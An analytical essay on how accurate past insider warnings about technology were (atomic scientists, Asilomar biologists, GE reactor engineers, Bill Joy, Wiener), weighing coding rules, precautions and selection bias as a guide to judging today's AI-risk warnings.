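Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1947 he publicly refused to share his work with people developing guided missiles. In 1950 he predicted that automatic machinery would cause worse unemployment than the Depression of the 1930s, but unemployment did not reach that level in the decades that followed. In 1960 he raised a problem that AI safety researchers still study, warning that people should be very sure a machine's purpose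 was the one they really wanted, in case they could not interfere once it had started.

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, also of MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that some users confided in it as though it understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should never hand certain decisions over to computers. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reviewed the book harshly. Weizenbaum's warning was mostly about human dignity, so it is hard to judge as a prediction of large-scale harm.

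### How the coding rule changes the score

The table judges the four main cases on four separate questions.

| Case | Was the hazard real? | Did the predicted harm occur? | Did precautions intervene? | Did fellow experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945 | Yes | The arms race did, but nuclear war between rivals has not | Partly, through treaties and fear of retaliation | Divided, even within the project |
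| Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Probably very small | No | Yes, a pause and then laboratory rules | Many objected, but they complied |
| GE engineers, 1976 | Yes for the containment, doubtful for all life on Earth | Serious accidents did, but not for the reason Bridenbaugh gave | Yes, stronger containments | Few in public, some officials in private |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Yes for engineered viruses, disputed for the rest | Not so far | Hardly any of those he wanted | Mostly not |

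Each answer is a judgement, and someone else could reasonably answer differently. The atomic scientists' scores in the table are based on the arms race and the destruction of cities in later wars, because those were the main things they were trying to prevent. The scores don't count the bombings of Japan, which killed well over 100,000 people.

Anyone who wants a success rate also has to decide which column matters. The same four cases can support almost any answer.

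| What counts as a correct warning | Cases that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The worst predicted harm happened | None | 0 of 4 |
| Something serious that the speakers predicted happened | Atomic scientists, GE engineers | 2 of 4 |
| At least part of the hazard was real | Atomic scientists, GE engineers, Joy | 3 of 4 |
| The worst harm happened, or people took precautions and it did not | Atomic scientists, Berg, GE engineers | 3 of 4 |
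| The same, but leaving out Joy because it is too early to judge him | Atomic scientists, Berg, GE engineers | 3 of 3 |

Someone who thinks AI insiders exaggerate can therefore choose a rule under which none of the earlier warnings succeeded, and someone who agrees with them can choose one under which all did, without either getting a fact wrong. The choice matters most for Berg's case, which is a false alarm if only real hazards count and a success if every precaution followed by safety counts.

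Adding a case would also change the scores. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory in Livermore, and Gofman had produced plutonium for the Manhattan Project. From 1969 they argued that reactors' routine releases of radiation could cause many cancers. Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, then led the commission. In 1971 it "retreated" and proposed stricter limits, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*. Their warning would count as another success if warnings are scored by whether precautions followed, but as another failure if a disaster has to occur.

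### When people take precautions and nothing happens

A warning that leads to good precautions can look foolish afterwards. If nothing goes wrong, either the precautions worked or there was never much danger, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

It tells us little, as we can see with some invented numbers. Suppose an outsider thinks a hazard is 50% likely to be real. If it is real, the chance of disaster is 80% without precautions and 10% with them. If it isn't, there will be no disaster either way.

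If nobody takes precautions and nothing happens, the probability that the hazard was real falls from 50% to (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If people do take precautions and nothing happens, it falls only to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 47%. The better the precautions, the less people can learn from a safe outcome about whether the hazard was real.

Researchers can also test a hazard directly, as they did with the tumour virus and the mice, or see what happens when the precautions end. After governments relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA, the number of experiments grew enormously and the feared epidemics still did not come. The hazard in Berg's case now looks small because of these two kinds of evidence, whereas the absence of an epidemic during the moratorium would have shown very little.

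When engineers reanalysed the forces on GE's Mark I reactor containment, they decided that it needed strengthening. In 1986, Harold Denton, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was still telling the industry that he felt less comfortable with GE's containments than with larger ones, ABC News reports. The commission says its staff later concluded that properly designed vents could significantly reduce the risk at Mark I plants.

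Warnings about nuclear war are harder to assess, because nobody can test what would have happened without any precautions. The best substitute for such a test is evidence from near misses. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Events like this are evidence that the danger was real, although they cannot show how close the world came to war.

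A precaution can be sensible even if it proves unnecessary, like a hospital test for chest pain that turns out to be harmless. Berg's group did not know in 1974 what the mouse experiments would show in 1979, and a pause of some months was a small sacrifice for time to find out.

### Why the remembered warnings are a biased sample

Reporters telephoned Bridenbaugh in 2011 because reactors of the kind he had criticised were in trouble at Fukushima. Without the tsunami, few people would have thought about his resignation that year. An engineer who resigned over a design that never failed would probably be much harder to find. People tend to remember warnings when a disaster follows, so remembered warnings are more likely to look correct than warnings chosen at random.

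Fame has a similar effect, since historians have many more records of what Szilard and Franck wrote than of what technicians told their supervisors. Famous or amusing false alarms also survive, so the bias does not always favour the people who gave warnings.

Counting only public warnings also leaves out those made privately. Hanauer's objection to the containment was arguably as well informed as Bridenbaugh's, but he made it inside the government. If officials had listened and banned the design, the public might have had no dispute to remember.

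The list also leaves out insiders who should have given a warning and did not. The American chemist Thomas Midgley developed leaded petrol, and in 1924 he washed his hands in the lead additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe. He later helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerator gases that turned out to damage the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who identified that danger in 1974, had not invented the gases. A study of how far to trust insiders would have to count both people like Midgley and the many insiders whose reassurances were correct.

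Studying only the builders can also give a false picture of a debate. According to Walker's history, few critics of nuclear power were nuclear physicists or engineers. The Union of Concerned Scientists had a future Nobel laureate in physics, Henry Kendall, but could not get enough press coverage for its warnings about reactor meltdowns. In November 1972 he and a colleague recruited Ralph Nader, a lawyer famous for his campaign for safer cars, who soon became the best-known critic of nuclear power. A trade magazine observed that Nader brought them publicity they could not have gotten on their own. Politicians who want to regulate AI now rely on the authority of engineers, rather than that of a celebrity as these scientists did.

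Four cases would be too few for a base rate even without these biases. If they were a random sample and two counted as correct, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The cases are also not independent. Two of them concern nuclear technology, and Joy discussed the atomic scientists at length in his essay. A proper estimate would need a large collection of warnings and reassurances, gathered before anyone checked how they turned out.

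### Better on hazards than on politics

The cases are more useful for comparing the claims within each warning, because the same people made every claim in it. In general, the insiders did better on questions close to their own work. Bridenbaugh was right that the containment needed strengthening. Minor's claim that reactors threatened all life covered accidents, waste, terrorism and nuclear weapons, but his work designing control systems qualified him to judge only some of these risks. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake about radiologists when he predicted what hospitals would do from what AI could learn.

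The warnings' record on timing is less clear. The atomic scientists predicted the Soviet bomb much better than Groves did, but they greatly underestimated how powerful bombs would become. The first forecast depended on how quickly other physicists could repeat known work, while the second depended on inventions nobody had made yet, as most forecasts about AI do. Wiener expected mass unemployment too soon, and the GE engineers gave no date that anyone could check.

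The insiders were worst at predicting how people would respond:

- Franck and colleagues doubted that Americans who understood the bomb would support using it first. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved of the bombings, although few of them yet knew much about the effects of radiation.
- Minor was confident that an informed public would turn against nuclear power, four months before Californians voted the other way.
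- The biologists at Asilomar hoped to regulate themselves, but in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some of the work at Harvard and MIT.
- Joy wanted scientists to give up whole lines of research, and hardly anyone did.

Berg and his colleagues made the most successful request, and they needed the least help from politicians. They named particular experiments and asked other biologists to postpone them. Anyone who wanted to try one often had to ask people like Cohen for the materials. Waiting also meant giving up fairly little, because the new methods had no practical use yet, as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) acknowledges. By contrast, Szilard's group needed a president to change his plans during a war, and GE's engineers were asking an industry to shut down plants it had already paid for.

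Those who sacrificed more to give a warning were not consistently more accurate. Joy and Berg gave up little, and one was partly right while the other raised what now looks like a false alarm. The GE engineers gave up their careers at the company, and they were right about the containment but probably wrong about the danger to all life on the planet.
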